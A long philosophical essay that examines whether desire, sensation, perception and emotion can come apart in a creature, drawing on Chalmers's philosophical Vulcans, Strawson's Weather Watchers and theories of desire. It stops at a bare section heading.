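# Whether Desire, Sensation, Perception and Emotion Can Exist Separately in a Creature

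## What it would mean for desire, sensation, perception and emotion to come apart

Affective experience is felt experience that is good or bad for the one who has it, such as pain, joy or dread. Many philosophers hold that the capacity for it gives a creature moral status, meaning that the creature matters morally for its own sake. Jeremy Bentham's test in 1789 was whether a creature can suffer, and Peter Singer used much the same test in *Animal Liberation* (1975). In humans, feeling good or bad almost always comes with bodily sensations, information about the world, wants and emotions. Some may object that it makes no sense to suppose a creature could have some of these without the others. Whether this objection holds affects which animals, and perhaps which machines, a moral theory should count.

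When someone leans on a hot stove, they feel a burning in the palm, and their nervous system detects that something is damaging the skin, and where. The burning is unpleasant, the person wants it to stop, and afterwards they are a little afraid when they reach across the stove. People ordinarily call all this getting burned, but it includes at least five things: a sensation, a perception of damage, unpleasantness, a desire and an emotion. Even in this case, they don't all happen at the same time. The hand usually jerks back before the pain starts, and the fear lasts weeks longer than the burning.

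### What the words mean

A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to feel the burning in the palm, but not to grow new skin afterwards.

From here on, "sensation" means a felt sensory or bodily quality, such as burning or redness. People also use the word for any felt experience, including a pang of regret. The related word "sentience" is also ambiguous. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, finds that writers use it for consciousness in general, for affective consciousness in particular, and for sensory responsiveness with or without consciousness.

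The force of a slogan like "no preferences without sensation" depends on what "sensation" means. If it means any felt experience, the slogan means that nothing unconscious can want anything, which is a serious claim and hard to refute. If it means sensory qualities, the slogan is much harder to defend. In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies adapts an example from Fred Feldman in which an injured motorcyclist has taken an anaesthetic so strong that he has no sensations at all, yet he is pleased to have survived. The case is imaginary but easy to imagine, and in it the motorcyclist has a good feeling without any sensory quality.

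Perception is taking in information about the world or the body, whether or not anyone feels it. An amputee who feels pain in a missing hand has the sensation, but there is no hand to perceive. The stove case involves sensation, perception and unpleasantness, and the everyday word "pain" covers all three. *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status* (DeGrazia, 2020) describes two systems behind human pain that are largely, though probably not entirely, discrete. One carries information about the intensity and bodily location of the noxious stimulus to the somatosensory cortex. The other registers unpleasantness and motivates a response, through the anterior cingulate cortex and the frontal lobe. This anatomy gives some reason to expect that damage to one system might spare the other, but it is not an example of that happening.

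Valence is the positive or negative character of a state. Felt valence is valence that is part of experience, such as the unpleasantness of the burn.

"Aversion" also has two senses. Felt aversion is unpleasantness, while motivational aversion is a tendency to avoid something. A bacterium that swims away from a toxin has the tendency, but few people would say it feels anything unpleasant. So "there is no fear without aversion" could mean that fear always feels bad or that it always inclines a creature to get away. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, and evidence about how frightened people behave is not enough by itself to establish how they feel.

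A desire, or preference, is a state that favours one outcome over another and tends to guide choice. Philosophers disagree about whether it must also involve feeling. Chalmers holds that a being that believes a goal is worth pursuing and acts on that belief has the standard functional profile of desire, whether or not it feels pleasure. Smithies holds that to feel a desire for something is to feel pleasure at the thought of having it or displeasure at the thought of going without. DeGrazia similarly distinguishes having a built-in aim from caring about it. A self-driving car presumably has the aim of arriving intact but does not care whether it does. A creature that cares tends to feel satisfied when its aims succeed and frustrated when they fail.

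If "desire" includes feeling by definition, then desire without feeling is impossible in the same way that a married bachelor is, and we learn nothing about creatures from that. The car or the bee still has a state that guides it. We would need another name for that state, and we would still have all the same questions about it.

Emotion is the least clear-cut of the five because it looks like a compound. Fear typically includes taking something to be dangerous, bodily changes, a characteristic feeling and an inclination to avoid the thing feared, and theorists disagree about which of these *is* the fear. In an 1884 article, William James identified fear with the feeling of the bodily changes. He argued that people are afraid because they tremble, the reverse of the common-sense view. Smithies identifies fear with displeasure at the thing feared.

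### The objection

The case against separation is that wanting, sensing, perceiving and feeling an emotion occur together in the thousands of examples each person has from their own life, and that nobody can imagine them apart. Someone who tries to picture a creature that prefers warmth to cold but feels nothing will picture an animal shivering and then settling down contentedly by the fire, which includes feeling. Without the shiver and the contentment, the creature looks like a thermostat, which prefers nothing. Similarly, if fear of a bear loses its unpleasantness and every trace of wanting to be elsewhere, only the belief that there is a bear nearby remains. On this view, desire, sensation, perception and emotion are aspects of a single thing, so there is no answer to the moral question of which of them matters.

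Published arguments come close to this, but each supports a narrower claim. James asked his readers to imagine a strong emotion and then subtract the feelings of its bodily symptoms. He thought only a cold and neutral intellectual state would remain. Some of the people he tried this on protested that they could not help laughing at a funny object. He replied that the task was to say what would remain of the emotion without those feelings, not to stop laughing. In *Consciousness and Emotion*, Whiting opens with James's passage before asking whether emotions are always conscious.

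Philosophers sometimes imagine a person whose experiences of red and green are swapped, or a being that behaves like a person but has no experience at all. DeLancey's *Emotion and the function of consciousness* (1996) points out that these thought experiments always use perceptual states such as colour vision. DeLancey argues that they become absurd when applied to emotions, because the ordinary concept of an emotion makes the experience inseparable from its power to motivate. The article also claims inductive support from the science of emotion and motivation, though later findings could change that. The conceptual argument only tells us about the concept people have, and actual creatures might not fit it.

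Jacobson argues in *Evaluating Consciousness* that perceptual experience in every sense modality feels good or bad to some degree. If that is right, even a conscious glimpse of a wall is never perfectly neutral. The claim does not cover information that a creature takes in without any experience.

The proposed links are between emotion and bodily feeling, between emotional experience and motivation, and between perceptual experience and felt valence. No one cited here argues that each of the four requires all the others. When James imagines subtracting bodily feeling from an emotion, a cool perception of the situation remains, with no emotion in it.

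### Dependence that runs one way

Franz Brentano worked out this asymmetry in lectures in Vienna in 1890 and 1891. *Franz Brentano on the Ontology of Mind* (Mulligan and Smith, 1985) gives a detailed account of them. One part of a mind is separable from another if it can go on existing once the other has ceased. Seeing and hearing are separable in both directions, because each can continue without the other. Seeing and noticing are separable in only one direction, because a person can see a thing without noticing it but cannot notice what they see without seeing it. Brentano thought fear depends on a presumption that something may happen, that this presumption depends on an idea of the thing, and that all of them need a subject. On his account, a person cannot fear being burned without having the idea of being burned, but can keep the idea after the fear has gone.

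"A needs B" means that A cannot occur without B. A single real case of A without B refutes this claim, but a case of B without A does not. Researchers speak of a *dissociation* when one component is present and another is absent or greatly reduced. A *double dissociation* is a pair of cases, one with A but not B and the other with B but not A. Both cases are needed to refute dependence in both directions. If B is only reduced, a defender of the claim that A needs B can say that the remaining B was enough. Smithies raises this objection about depression and anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, since both diminish a person's capacity for pleasure and displeasure without removing it.

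Five components yield twenty claims of the form "A needs B", since each of the five might need any of the other four. Read literally, the objection includes all twenty. The stove case is a counterexample to one of them, because the fear continues after the burning has stopped. A more modest objection is that fear needs some bodily sensation or other, or that wanting needs some feeling or other. These weaker claims are seriously disputed, but establishing them would not show that sensation needs fear or that perception needs desire. Smithies, for example, accepts dependence in one direction and denies it in the other. He thinks feelings of emotion and desire are hedonic feelings, that is, feelings of pleasure or displeasure. He also thinks it plausible that some conscious experience is not hedonic, and he finds no incoherence in a conscious creature that never feels good or bad.

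Brentano also recognised parts that we can distinguish but not separate. A blue patch has a colour and a position, but nobody could cut it into a piece that is only colour and a piece that is only position. Dewalque (2013), in *Brentano and the parts of the mental*, sums this up by saying that unity does not imply simplicity. The unpleasantness of a burn might be a part of this kind, distinct from the heat and the location but unable to exist on its own. Showing that two components never occur separately therefore does not show that they are one component. Likewise, having separate words, or even good definitions, for two things is no evidence that they can exist separately.

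### Apart in an episode, in an individual, or in a kind of creature

"Without" is ambiguous too. A component may be missing from one episode, as when someone glances at a wall and feels nothing about it. It may also be missing from an individual who has lost a capacity that other members of the species have, or from a whole kind of creature that never had it. DeGrazia takes seriously the possibility that bees are creatures of this last kind, conscious but never experiencing anything as pleasant or unpleasant, although he guesses that conscious bees would have feelings as well.

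Chalmers moves fairly openly from one of these levels to the next. He argues that people are motivated to do many mundane things with no associated affect. If motivation without affect is possible, he says, it is hard to see why a being with no capacity for affect at all couldn't in principle have motivation.

Someone may feel nothing while brushing their teeth tonight, but the habit may have formed years ago out of praise, disgust and the pleasantness of a clean mouth, much as a pianist can play a sonata from memory only after learning it from the score. In a creature with a long history of feeling, an episode like this shows that motivation can continue for a while without affect, but not that it could start without it.

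The same worry applies on a larger scale to evidence from patients. Someone who loses a capacity at fifty still has goals, memories and concepts that formed over fifty years while the capacity was working. People born without a capacity are better evidence because they have no such history, but they still have brains that evolved in ancestors who had it.

Even if two components always occur together in humans, it also doesn't follow that they must occur together in every kind of creature. Suppose researchers never found a person who was afraid without finding it unpleasant. That might reflect the nature of fear, or it might equally reflect how mammalian brains happen to connect one system to another. In the second case, a differently built creature could have the fear without the unpleasantness. A clear example of a kind of creature that has one component without another would do most to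 settle whether the components must go together, but it is also the hardest to verify, because animals such as bees can't report what they experience.

### Why moral status brings the question up

Chalmers holds that a being has partial moral status if it matters for its own sake to any extent, and full moral status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way. Three views differ on what gives a being moral status. According to affective sentientism, all beings capable of affective experience have it, and only those beings do. Consciousness sentientism instead grants it to all and only beings capable of any phenomenal consciousness. According to motivational sentientism, which Luke Roelofs proposed in reply to Chalmers, moral status depends on consciousness that presents its subject with reasons to act. This may include a conscious judgment that something is worth doing,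 even without pleasure or displeasure.

Smithies calls his version of the affective view "hedonic", Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) uses "valence sentientism", and "narrow sentientism" is also in use. These labels are not always exact synonyms. In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, an earlier draft of his paper, Smithies leaves open whether the positive or negative character of desires and emotions comes down to pleasure and displeasure. Hunger and unrequited love feel unpleasant, but they present the food or the beloved as good. So how pleasant or unpleasant an affective experience feels may be separable from whether it presents its object as good or bad.

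If desire, sensation, perception and emotion never occur separately, the three views pick out the same creatures and there is little left to argue about. Smithies likewise says that his dispute with Chalmers depends on the assumption that some conscious experience has no hedonic valence. The objection would then help affective sentientism, because it implies that the standard counterexample to that view is impossible. That counterexample is Chalmers's philosophical Vulcan, an imagined conscious being that thinks, perceives and acts but has no affective experience.

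If these components can exist separately, we have to ask which of them makes a painful burn bad. In *Suffering without Subjectivity*, Carruthers (2004) argues that the harm of pain is the frustrated desire to be rid of the sensation, not the sensation itself. He also argues that a creature would deserve sympathy even if it felt no disappointment when its desires were frustrated, and admits that both claims are controversial. DeGrazia would call that creature's desires mere built-in aims. He imagines a robot that perceives, thinks and remembers but cares about nothing, and concludes that it has no interests and no moral status, however much people might admire it.

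## Imagined creatures that lack a component, and what imagining them shows

Bees cannot report what they feel, but philosophers can stipulate what an imagined creature feels. Imagining a creature is not evidence that anything like it exists, but it lets us check the objection that some descriptions of creatures make no sense. We can write the descriptions out and look for what is wrong with them.

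### Creatures without affect

Chalmers took the name of his philosophical Vulcans from *Star Trek*. He notes that the Vulcans on television can presumably feel physical pain and pleasure, have ordinary emotions that they have learned to control, and have bouts of wild emotion every few years. A philosophical Vulcan sees and thinks consciously but has none of these feelings. She might spend her life on physics because she judges that it is important, but she never eats good food just for the enjoyment, and she never shows anger or joy. Smithies describes a second version, which he calls a "hedonic zombie". It behaves exactly as humans do, including weeping at funerals and complaining about its dinner, because unconscious motivations combine with conscious thoughts and perceptions to cause the behavior that feelings normally cause.

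Galen Strawson had already described something similar in his book *Mental Reality* (1994). His Aldebaranians have beliefs, sensations and thoughts but no affective states. They also have what he calls "M states", which combine with their beliefs to make them move in ways that look purposeful. *Galen got there first* (2005), a blog post that quotes the passage, adds that its author had come up with the same creature under the name "the Neutrals". Strawson ties desire to affect and doesn't think these creatures have desires, but the label "M state" allows readers who disagree to accept his whole description.

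Immanuel Kant imagines a more passive version in a lecture that Chalmers quotes. He supposes that rational beings lose the faculty of pleasure and displeasure while their powers of knowledge grow without limit. He thinks they would know every object without being moved by any of them.

Smithies's own example is the Blob, an alien that drifts on the ocean floor and cannot move itself. It has a few sensations, perceptions and thoughts. When it sees something red it may think "that is red", but it doesn't care whether red things come or go, or whether it goes on existing. Smithies notes that the Blob meets Chalmers's definition of a Vulcan. The term therefore covers both a dedicated physicist and this much simpler creature. Someone who finds the physicist incoherent because she pursues goals without caring about them may still find the Blob coherent.

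### Creatures that lack action, sensation or desire

Strawson's Weather Watchers live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they cannot behave in any way and are not disposed to.

Strawson's Weather Watchers, imagined creatures that have desires but no dispositions to act, must lack more than working limbs. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) points out that paralysed people still have dispositions to act, and that paralysis is frustrating partly because those dispositions lead to nothing. One might reply that Weather Watchers have such dispositions too, since they would act if someone turned them into creatures that could. Milligan follows Strawson in rejecting this reply, because by that standard a pile of chemicals is disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, so long as someone first arranges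 it into a person. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story shows that a disposition to act is not the core of wanting, but he finds much less argument for Strawson's further claim that pleasure and displeasure are essential to wanting.

Chalmers also considers an extreme kind of Weather Watcher that perceives and thinks about the weather but has no affect, action or motivation. His pure thinkers also lack sensory experience. They have rich conscious thoughts about, say, mathematics, and he compares them to Avicenna's flying man, who floats in the air with no sensory input. Chalmers isn't sure how far he can take this removal of components, because making a judgment is arguably a mental action, and a creature that spends its time thinking about mathematics seems to want to do so. One could stipulate that it has only a brute disposition to think, without wanting to, but he says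 it is less clear that such a creature is possible.

Pure thinkers also need not be conscious. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) compares them with Zoe, a character who thinks without sensory experience. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel invented her to argue that there is a conscious experience of thinking beyond sensory experience. Zoe is not quite a pure thinker, because she had sensory experiences in the past and still processes sensory information. Chalmers sympathises with Kriegel's conclusion but says that the possibility of pure thinkers does not depend on it. Even if all conscious experience were sensory, a being with no conscious experience might still think. Thought without sensation could therefore be conscious or unconscious, and an argument against one possibility may not rule out the other.

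McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, describes creatures that feel pleasure and pain but have almost no other mental states. These "unconnected individuals" have no memory, desire, intention, hope or fear, and so no psychological link to their own past or future, though they may move by instinct or reflex. He suggests that a foetus that has only just become conscious is arguably in this condition for a while, and that some simple animals are presumably in it permanently, but he says his argument needs only the possibility of such creatures. Smithies discusses a more extreme example from Andrew Lee, in which a single creature inhabits an otherwise empty universe and experiences only pain.

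| Creature | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical Vulcan | Conscious perception and thought; often goals and action | All affective experience |
| Aldebaranian | Beliefs, sensations, thoughts, states that cause purposive-looking movement | All affective states |
| Blob | A few sensations, perceptions and thoughts | Affective experience, action |
| Weather Watcher | Sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs, desires | Behaviour and any disposition to behave |
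| Extreme Weather Watcher | Perception and thought | Affect, action, motivation |
| Pure thinker | Thought | Sensory experience, affect, motivation to act |
| Unconnected individual | Pleasure and pain | Memory, desire, intention, hope, fear |

The Aldebaranians act without affect, and the Weather Watchers have affect but do not act. If both were real, they would show a double dissociation between affect and the motivation to act. But both are only imagined, and a defender of the objection will say that at least one of the descriptions is incoherent.

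### Whether any experience is neutral

The most direct way to rule out Vulcans is to claim that every conscious state involves some affect. A conscious creature without affect would then be a contradiction, which would rule out both the Blob and the physicist. Jacobson's view that all perceptual experience feels good or bad to some degree lends some support to this claim.

Chalmers has three replies. First, many mundane perceptions and thoughts seem to have no affect, or an insignificant amount. Second, standard scientific models of affect allow for positive, negative and neutral states. Third, if there are both good and bad feelings, it is hard to resist the conclusion that there is a neutral point between them.

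*Affect as a Psychological Primitive* (2009), by the psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Eliza Bliss-Moreau, may be the best scientific case for the other side. They argue that affect is a basic property of the human mind that psychology cannot break down into simpler mental parts. Their model places a person's feelings on a plane, with one axis running from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from low to high arousal. They call a person's position on this plane "core affect" and think it influences learning and consciousness as well as emotion. It makes biological sense to expect something like this, because a living body always needs something, even if only a change of position, and it would be useful for the brain to keep a running summary of how things are going.

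Even if people occupy some point on this plane at every waking moment, they may not always feel good or bad, because the centre of the plane is neutral. To exclude neutral experience, someone would have to show that people never pass through the centre, which is a much stronger claim. The biological reason concerns creatures with bodies to look after, so it gives no grounds for thinking that a pure thinker must have moods.

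Gasper, Spencer and Hu (2019), in *Does Neutral Affect Exist?*, review the evidence on the centre between positive and negative affect. They argue that neutral affect is a felt experience that carries information about value and influences how people think and behave. They also argue against the beliefs that nobody can feel neutral because people are always feeling something, and that a state must be positive or negative to count as affect.

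This supports Chalmers's claim that an experience can be neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but it doesn't establish that an experience can lack affect. If feeling neutral is itself an affective state, a person who looks at a wall and feels neutral is still having a kind of affective experience. On Chalmers's definition, a neutral state doesn't count as affective. A critic who uses the word more broadly can accept the same evidence and still say that no one has found a human experience without affect.

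Introspection won't settle this either. If someone reports feeling nothing about the wall, the feeling may be absent or just too faint to notice. A critic can always say it was too faint. But that weakens the objection, because it relied on people's familiarity with their own experience, and people aren't familiar with feelings too faint to notice.

### From a neutral moment to a neutral creature

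Even if some human experiences are neutral, a Vulcan's must all be neutral, and she must lack the capacity for any other kind.

Even if any one experience could be neutral, it doesn't follow that all of a creature's experiences could be. Any one month can be drier than the average for its year, for example, but not all twelve. Whether neutral experiences are like this depends on what makes them neutral. If they feel neutral only by contrast with better and worse ones, a creature that had never felt good or bad could not *feel neutral*. It could still have experiences that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant, which is all the definition of a Vulcan requires. The critic therefore has to explain why a creature could not experience red at all unless it sometimes felt good or bad.

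Chalmers's argument from a neutral point also has a gap, because feelings may not lie on a single scale. If they do, and they change without jumps, anyone who goes from feeling good to feeling bad must pass through zero. But someone leaving a job they half liked can be pleased and sorry at once, and could go from mostly pleased to mostly sorry without a neutral moment in between. Even if there is a neutral point, it lies on a scale of good and bad feelings, which a Vulcan doesn't have.

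He also suggests thinking of Vulcans as the far end of a range, where some people feel much less joy and suffering than others and a Vulcan feels none. A red square on a screen turns grey if we reduce its saturation to zero, but disappears if we reduce its width to zero. Small reductions in either still leave a square. Similarly, people with a narrow emotional range show that affect can be greatly reduced while consciousness continues, but they don't show whether consciousness would survive without any affect, as the square does without colour, or disappear, as the square does without width.

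The critic needs an argument that feeling is like width. Perhaps a mind without feelings would have nothing to direct its attention, so none of its perceptions would become conscious. That is a claim about what feelings do in human minds. To show that conscious perception is impossible without feelings, the critic would also have to show that nothing else could direct attention, and a loud bang seems to get people's attention before they have any feeling about it.

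If some conscious moments are completely neutral, then it is false that every conscious state must feel good or bad. The quickest proof that Vulcans are impossible relies on that claim, so it would fail. But neutral moments would not show that a creature could be neutral all the time.

### Three mistakes in imagining a Vulcan

Someone who thinks Vulcans are coherent can still fail to imagine one. Smithies lists three ways this can happen, and thinks each makes the case for Vulcans' moral status look stronger than it is.

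People trying to imagine a Vulcan may take away only sensory pleasure and pain. Smithies holds that all pleasure is about something, and that sensory pleasure is the special case in which it is about a sensation or what a sensation represents. A creature that is numb all over but enjoys a good proof still feels pleasure, so, like the anaesthetised motorcyclist, it is not a Vulcan.

People who imagine a Vulcan may also leave it with felt desires and emotions. Smithies holds that these are pleasant or unpleasant, so a physicist who longs for a result isn't a Vulcan. He allows that a Vulcan can consciously judge that a result would be good, since a person can make that judgment without feeling pleasure.

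The remaining mistake is to picture someone whose feelings are weak. Spock is an example, and so are people with depression or anhedonia.

When a Vulcan physicist learns that ten years of work have come to nothing because of a loose cable, most readers will imagine her feeling a moment of dismay, or at least tightening her jaw. If they remove that reaction, they often still imagine a faint, dignified sadness. Without the sadness, she notes that the result is invalid, judges that the question still matters, and orders a new cable. It is surprisingly hard to keep imagining her without emotion for more than a few sentences.

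One could object that the second item on the list relies on Smithies's view of what desire and emotion feel like. Someone who thinks a desire can have a neutral feel, like a bare pull towards something, will say that the physicist could still feel such a pull. This matters less because Chalmers doesn't need her to *feel* any desire. He credits her with evaluative judgments and with non-affective desires that rest on them. Whether those are really desires is a separate dispute, and his description of her holds either way.

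People on both sides can misjudge what their imagining shows. Those who say they can easily imagine a Vulcan may have imagined Spock, who has some feelings. Those who say they can't may have tried, kept imagining a creature with feelings, and mistaken a fact about how they imagine other people for a fact about Vulcans. Not imagining any pleasure is also different from imagining that there is no pleasure. Someone who pictures a grey wall without thinking about how it feels to look at it has only done the first.

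### What imagination can and cannot prove

"I can't imagine it" can mean that someone tried and failed, or that they saw why the thing is impossible. Nobody can picture a thousand-sided figure clearly enough to tell it from one with 999 sides, but such a figure is possible, and geometers can describe it exactly. A barber who shaves all the men in his village who don't shave themselves, and no one else, sounds ordinary, but he can't exist, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't.

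Stephen Yablo's *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993) distinguishes claims that a person finds conceivable, inconceivable or undecidable. A claim is conceivable for someone if they can imagine a situation that they take to make it true, and inconceivable if every situation they can imagine seems to them to make it false. It is undecidable for them if neither holds. Someone who tries to imagine a preference without feeling, and ends up with either a shivering animal or a thermostat, has usually shown only that the possibility of such a preference is undecidable for them. They have tried two situations, and to find it inconceivable they would need a reason to think that every other situation they could imagine would fail too.

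In *Does Conceivability Entail Possibility?* (2002), Chalmers distinguishes what is "prima facie" conceivable, or conceivable on first appearances, from what is "ideally" conceivable, or still conceivable after perfect reasoning. The barber is conceivable only in the first sense. Ideal conceivability is much better evidence of possibility, but nobody is an ideal reasoner. Someone who thinks about a Vulcan for ten minutes and finds no contradiction has evidence that it is prima facie conceivable. That evidence gets somewhat stronger if hostile philosophers spend several years looking for a contradiction and don't find one either.

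David Hume gave an older and more direct argument from concepts to separability, but it has an exception that may apply here. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he held that whatever is different is distinguishable, and that the imagination can separate whatever is distinguishable. This principle implies that fear is separable from displeasure, and sensation from desire, since people can tell them apart. Hume discussed the exception using a globe of white marble. We can't separate its colour from its shape, but we learn to distinguish them by comparing it with a black globe, which has the same shape, and a white cube, which has the same colour. The same goes for the colour and position of Brentano's blue patch. People may have learned to distinguish the unpleasantness of a burn from its heat in the same way, by comparing burns with hot baths and stubbed toes. If so, Hume's principle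 doesn't show that the unpleasantness and the heat are separable.

In *Sympathy and subjectivity*, Carruthers identifies a bias that affects all such thought experiments. People often try to work out what a cat perceives by imagining the world from its point of view. They always imagine a conscious perception, because they don't know how to imagine any other kind, so the cat's perceptions would seem obviously conscious even if they weren't. Carruthers uses this point to explain away the intuition against his controversial theory that the perceptions of nearly all animals are unconscious, but the point doesn't depend on the theory. He cites absent-minded driving as a human example of unconscious perception. If he is right about it, millions of people have perceptions every day that they can't imagine from the inside.

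The bias affects some of our creatures more than others. A Vulcan's perceptions are conscious, so we can easily imagine her seeing red. It is harder to imagine the hedonic zombie's unconscious motivations, or the Aldebaranians' M states if these are unfelt. Anyone who tries to imagine an unfelt motive from the inside will imagine feeling it, and then conclude that motives must be felt. When we remove consciousness itself, we should expect to fail to imagine the result whether or not it is possible, so our failure is not evidence either way.

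Carruthers also relies on imagination when he argues that the sensation of pain is not what makes pain bad. Some masochists put up with pain for the sake of what comes with it. A "pure" masochist, in certain circumstances, welcomes the sensation itself and wouldn't wish it away even if everything else could stay the same. Carruthers thinks such people probably exist, but says his argument requires only that they be conceivable. A critic can ask how anyone knows that the imagined sensation is the same one the rest of us hate. If welcoming a pain changes how it feels, the example changes both the sensation and the attitude toward it. The critic claims that the sensation can't stay the same when someone welcomes it, so simply declaring that it does is no answer.

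Finally, something can be impossible even if thinking about it reveals no contradiction. Before chemistry, people could suppose without inconsistency that water was an element. Most philosophers now think that water, being H2O, could not have been anything else, but it took experiments to discover that it is H2O. *Galen got there first* suggests that Strawson may see the link between desire and affect as an identity of this kind, known from experience rather than from the meanings of the words, though it says the text is unclear. If he does, we should not expect to refute him by describing Aldebaranians, but we should also not accept his view without the kind of evidence that chemists had.

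### A test for claims of impossibility

All of this suggests that anyone who says a creature is impossible on conceptual grounds should write down what it has and lacks, if possible without using the disputed word, as Strawson did with "M states". They should then derive a contradiction and state every extra premise they used. If they cannot, they should withdraw the claim, although they may still say that they find the creature hard to imagine or doubt it exists.

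Weather Watchers, for example, are described as desiring sunshine but having no disposition to do anything, and that description is not in itself contradictory. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker add a premise, set out in another blog post, *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), that an agent can desire something only if they have at least one kind of act available that they don't think is useless for bringing it about. The description contradicts this premise, so Döring and Eker deny that Weather Watchers have desires. The dispute is then about the premise. The post replies that we can imagine the desires but would never have grounds to attribute them, as with a force that an equal and opposite force always cancels out.

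McMahan's "unconnected individual" feels pleasure but has no desires. According to Smithies, Chris Heathwood thinks that being pleased about something consists in desiring it while believing that it is so. If sensory pleasure is also a matter of being pleased about a sensation, then McMahan's creature is contradictory. Smithies instead holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure on imagining it. On that theory, a creature that never imagined anything could enjoy the warmth of the sun and desire nothing. The two theories imply opposite answers about whether a creature could feel pleasure without desire, and we can't tell which theory is right by imagining one.

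To show that Vulcans are contradictory, one needs the premise that every conscious state feels good or bad. People who think Vulcans are possible deny this premise, so it needs independent support. Core affect gives it some support in humans, subject to the doubts about the neutral point, but very little in a creature with no body to regulate.

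## Whether there can be preferences without sensation or feeling

The claim that preferences need sensory qualities has a fairly simple counterexample. Whether preferences need any feeling at all depends on what a desire is, which philosophers disagree about.

### A preference without sensory feeling

Feldman's injured motorcyclist is a counterexample to the view that being pleased requires sensation. An anaesthetic has removed all his sensations, yet he is pleased to have survived. No real anaesthetic does this much, since it would have to take away sights and sounds as well as aches while leaving him awake and able to think.

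According to Smithies, Feldman assumes that all feelings are sensory. If they are, the motorcyclist is pleased without feeling anything, and being pleased is an attitude rather than a feeling. Smithies rejects the assumption and thinks the man feels a pleasure that isn't a sensation. On both views, his pleasure has no sensory quality.

Being pleased to be alive isn't quite the same as preferring to be alive, but it is hard to see how the motorcyclist could have one without the other. If a surgeon could somehow ask him, he would choose a safe operation over a risky one. He also enjoys the thought of having survived, which is enough for him to have a desire on theories that tie desire to pleasure.

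William James would probably have doubted that the motorcyclist was glad. If the man had no racing heart or warmth in his chest, James would have expected him to have only the unemotional thought "I survived". But the man might still choose the safe operation. If he did, he would seem to have a preference without any feeling at all, which is more than the example was meant to show.

The example covers a few hours in the life of a man who has had sensations since birth, so it is weak evidence about a pure thinker. Still, the main theories of desire require action, learning or pleasure, and none requires sensory qualities as such.

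### What wanting consists in

People want many things without feeling anything about them at the time. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) says he wants a holiday in the Seychelles but is aware of this desire only when something reminds him of it. Theories of desire therefore mostly describe dispositions, meaning what someone would do or feel in the right circumstances. The dispute is about whether a creature could want something if it would feel nothing about it in any circumstances.

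On the motivational theory, the mainstream view, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that one believes will make it more likely. Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version also defines belief, as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. For example, someone fetches an umbrella because they want to stay dry and believe it will rain, and this explanation doesn't mention feelings. Desire without feeling is possible on this theory, but only because the definition leaves out feeling. By the same definition, an unconscious zombie can want things. On mixed versions of the theory, a desire must motivate and may also have to produce feelings such as pleasure.

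According to Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), desires typically move people to act, make them pleased to get what they want, and make what they want work as a reward. Schroeder identifies desire with the last of these. He holds that to want something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward, in the sense that representing it as having happened contributes to a certain kind of learning signal. In humans, this signal comes from the brain's dopamine system. On this theory, action and pleasure are common effects of desire but not essential to it, so a creature could have desires and feel nothing. Schroeder supports the theory with evidence from neuroscience, not just a definition, claiming that the reward system also lies behind action and pleasure. His argument doesn't show that any actual creature has the learning signal without feeling.

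Strawson ties desire to pleasure instead. As Smithies puts it in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, to want something to be so is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleased on believing that it is so or displeased on believing that it isn't. His counterexample is Charlotte, who once saw a sport called bossaball on television. She wants to watch it again, but only while she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. Once she finds out either way, she loses interest. She has the desire now, although believing that it will be satisfied would never please her.

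Smithies therefore replaces believing with imagining. To want something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in it when imagining it or displeasure when imagining that it won't happen. The pleasure has to be in the thing imagined. If imagining rain gave someone a pleasant tingle in the toes, that alone wouldn't mean they wanted rain.

| Theory | What wanting something consists in | Could a creature that never feels anything want things? | How the theory yields this answer |
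|---|---|---|---|
| Motivational (Stalnaker) | A disposition to bring it about | Yes | By definition |
| Reward (Schroeder) | Representing it as a reward, which drives learning | Yes | Through an argument from neuroscience about what desire is |
| Hedonic (Strawson) | A disposition to feel pleased on believing it is so | No | By definition, though Strawson allows exceptions to the link in particular cases |
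| Hedonic (Smithies) | A disposition to feel pleasure in it when imagining it | No | By definition, with three arguments for the definition |

One of the three arguments is about self-knowledge. You have to ask other people whether they want another glass of wine, or watch what they do, but you can find out whether you want one by imagining having it and noticing how you feel. Smithies says this is easy to explain if the feeling is itself the desire, and harder if the desire is a disposition to act that the feeling merely indicates. This is a reasonable account of how people usually know what they want. But a Vulcan might know what she wants by asking herself what she thinks is important, so the argument doesn't show that feeling is the only way to know what one wants.

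Another argument uses counterexamples to the motivational theory. Strawson's Weather Watchers want sunshine but aren't disposed to do anything about it. David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain has the wrong causes and effects, and in Smithies's version the madman holds his hand over a flame. He feels just what we would feel, but the pain moves him to keep his hand there. Smithies thinks the madman wants the pain to stop. If so, there can be desire without motivation, but this doesn't show that desire requires feeling.

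The hedonic theory also has trouble with people who feel nothing for a long time. In another of Smithies's examples, Barbara is watching bossaball in a bar. She is numb from depression, though she doesn't know she is depressed. She asks the bartender not to change the channel because she hopes she will start to enjoy the game. Smithies says that she still has the disposition to feel pleasure and that depression only masks it, much as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. If her depression never lifted, she would go on making requests like this for the rest of her life without feeling anything, as a Vulcan would. Yet on the hedonic theory she would have desires and the Vulcan wouldn't. Smithies acknowledges that it is hard to explain in more basic terms how masking a disposition differs from eliminating it, but says this is a general problem for analyses of dispositions.

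### Radioman

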